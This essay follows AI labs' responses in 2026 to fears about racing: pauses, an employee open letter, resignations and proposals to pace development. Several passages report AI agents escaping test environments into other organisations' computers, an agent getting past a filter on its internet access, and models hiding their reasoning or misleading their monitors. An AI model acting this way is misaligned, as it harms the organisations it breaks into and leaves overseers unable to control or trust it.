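The replaceability argument can also be applied to a company. Suppose a laboratory is two months ahead of its nearest competitor and pauses for six months. The competitor catches up after two months and continues, so the pause delays the world's most advanced AI by only two months and puts a different company in front. If the laboratory had been a year ahead, the same pause would have caused a six-month delay. This calculation assumes the competitor works at the same speed whatever the leader does. If Amodei is right that a leading company speeds up the field, a pause by the leader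 would also slow the others a little, and the delay would be longer than two months.

Anthropic withdrew the promise because of competition. It lost some trust by doing so but avoided a possible loss of business. A promise that lapses when competitors are close doesn't bind a company when it is most tempted to cut corners. But Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in the same months suggests that it was still willing to make sacrifices for some of its principles.

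### A letter that a thousand employees could sign

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories wanted the means to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

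In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi admires the letter's wording because people could sign without believing that a slowdown was necessary now or accepting any particular view of the danger. For the same reason, the signatures can't show how many employees would accept a slowdown in their own work.

*Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea when CNN asked them, so their employees sacrificed very little by signing. Meta declined to comment, but its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed without that kind of public support.

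The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed only a week before the letter appeared, probably didn't give the organisers the idea for it, though it may have won them extra signatures. The concern stated in the letter is instead the prospect of AI automating AI research, and the organisers would probably have needed more than a week to collect so many names.

The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the Chinese news report *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, 刘 (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an invented example, two laboratories score 10 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and the other scores 12. Each will then race, and a voluntary agreement won't hold without a penalty for breaking it.

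People who expect a catastrophe should doubt that racing alone is worth 12, because a system that escapes control would harm the winner too. If racing alone is worth only 6, each laboratory prefers to slow down if it is confident that the other will, so the laboratories need assurance more than punishment. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the laboratory Thinking Machines, signed partly to create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. His approach makes sense if he is right that the companies would rather slow down together, but it won't be enough if some of them would still rather race alone.

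### The pauses after the break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

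In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

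These measures were a far greater sacrifice for the companies than a signature is for an employee, because the companies lost weeks of training and OpenAI gave up a planned product. But they did not stop for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the new release doesn't show that it broke its word.

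The pauses followed incidents, so they aren't strong evidence that the executives feared extinction. Any company whose software breaks into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix it. But the pauses do show that a laboratory can slow down for a few weeks without waiting for an international agreement.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

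Coxon gave up a lot of money by quitting Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and employees receive their first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that the *Wall Street Journal* put at about $2 trillion. If he had cared only about money, he would have waited two more months. He still held shares in OpenAI, though, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* points out, and in November he pledged to donate his equity.

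He left because of what he believed was coming, not because of misconduct he had seen. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that people under pressure to race would have to cut corners. The Hugging Face attack had made him more optimistic about agreements between American laboratories. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

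Coxon's absence probably did little to slow Anthropic, but his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That influence is hard to repeat, because the twentieth researcher to resign in protest will get much less attention than the first few.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He stayed at the company. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

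Coxon and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger, so their beliefs about it can't fully explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. The difference between their jobs might explain it. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure, if it changed anything inside the company, slowed that work. Hubinger's work is supposed to make models safer, so his departure might slow that instead. The distinction isn't perfect, because a safer model is also easier to sell.

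Two other safety researchers, Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton of Anthropic, left their companies within a week of Coxon. Both continued the same kind of work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. 刘 reports that Engels had long put the chance of AI escaping human control above 20 per cent, and that recent incidents had made him more worried. He turned down job offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so he probably gave up a good deal of pay. Benton said that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that people had learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents had reached the open internet.

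Signing *Pacing the Frontier* didn't commit anyone to the view that AI is too dangerous to work on, and other people may have left quietly. The small number of known departures, three compared with more than a thousand signatures, therefore doesn't necessarily show that researchers fail to act on their warnings.

### Amodei's plan and Zuckerberg's dissent

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that he had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a trend he could observe at his own company, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

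Amodei gave roughly the same diagnosis as Coxon, but he didn't leave his job or promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to negotiate with authoritarian states. The only step Anthropic committed to taking by itself was to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

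Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace AI development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This is a small example of the race to the top, in which one company's commitment led a competitor to match it. Musk replied, "Dario is right," but his reply included no commitment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development.

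A company that lets in outside evaluators risks exposing its secrets as well as being embarrassed. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. On 5 November they reported that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Amodei had promised that the company would not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Protecting a trade secret doesn't break that promise, but readers have to trust Anthropic that this was the reason. Mother Jones also points out that METR can't do its work without Anthropic's cooperation.

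Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the calls for a slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models because of safety and security concerns about it. Opposing the slowdown required no sacrifice from Meta, since an industry-wide limit would have restricted it too, but delaying the model did. Musk, by contrast, supported the call for a slowdown while raising money to go faster.

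### October to December 2026

In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. A company can keep a model from the public and still use it.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, when it, OpenAI and Google all had new models out. The Tom's Hardware article *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that the company's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about significant risks, and disclosure helps protect them from lawsuits if something goes wrong. This requirement can explain the warning, whatever the company's executives believed.

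Amodei's second essay also appeared in November. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI is developed and how far it can improve itself without people. He said Anthropic had already taken some first steps towards following these principles, and had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. A law that binds every company would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than restraint on its own, because its competitors would have to slow down too.

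Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures on the *perplexity* of its models and suggested that the industry could use this measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so a better model has a lower number. Governments or companies could use perplexity to define a speed limit, though a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show whether anyone can control the model. Publishing the figures gave competitors some information about OpenAI's progress but didn't commit OpenAI to any limit.

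*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, describes internal debates at the two companies and is based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some people wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Sources described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

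These employees were alarmed by what they had seen in internal tests. The report doesn't name them, which spared them most of the consequences of speaking but leaves readers unable to judge how much they were in a position to know. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

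Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in early trading that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Investors may have been reacting to the report, but the whole market had just fallen sharply during a leadership crisis at the chip maker Nvidia. Anthropic now has public shareholders who could lose money if it slows down, so a future pause might hurt its executives more than the summer pauses did.

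Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it was admitting outside evaluators in at least some form, and a former Anthropic employee had published another open letter. Zvi doubts that evaluators at either company have all the access the word "employee-like" implies. He thinks the companies mean well but have trade secrets to protect, which makes full access hard for them to grant.
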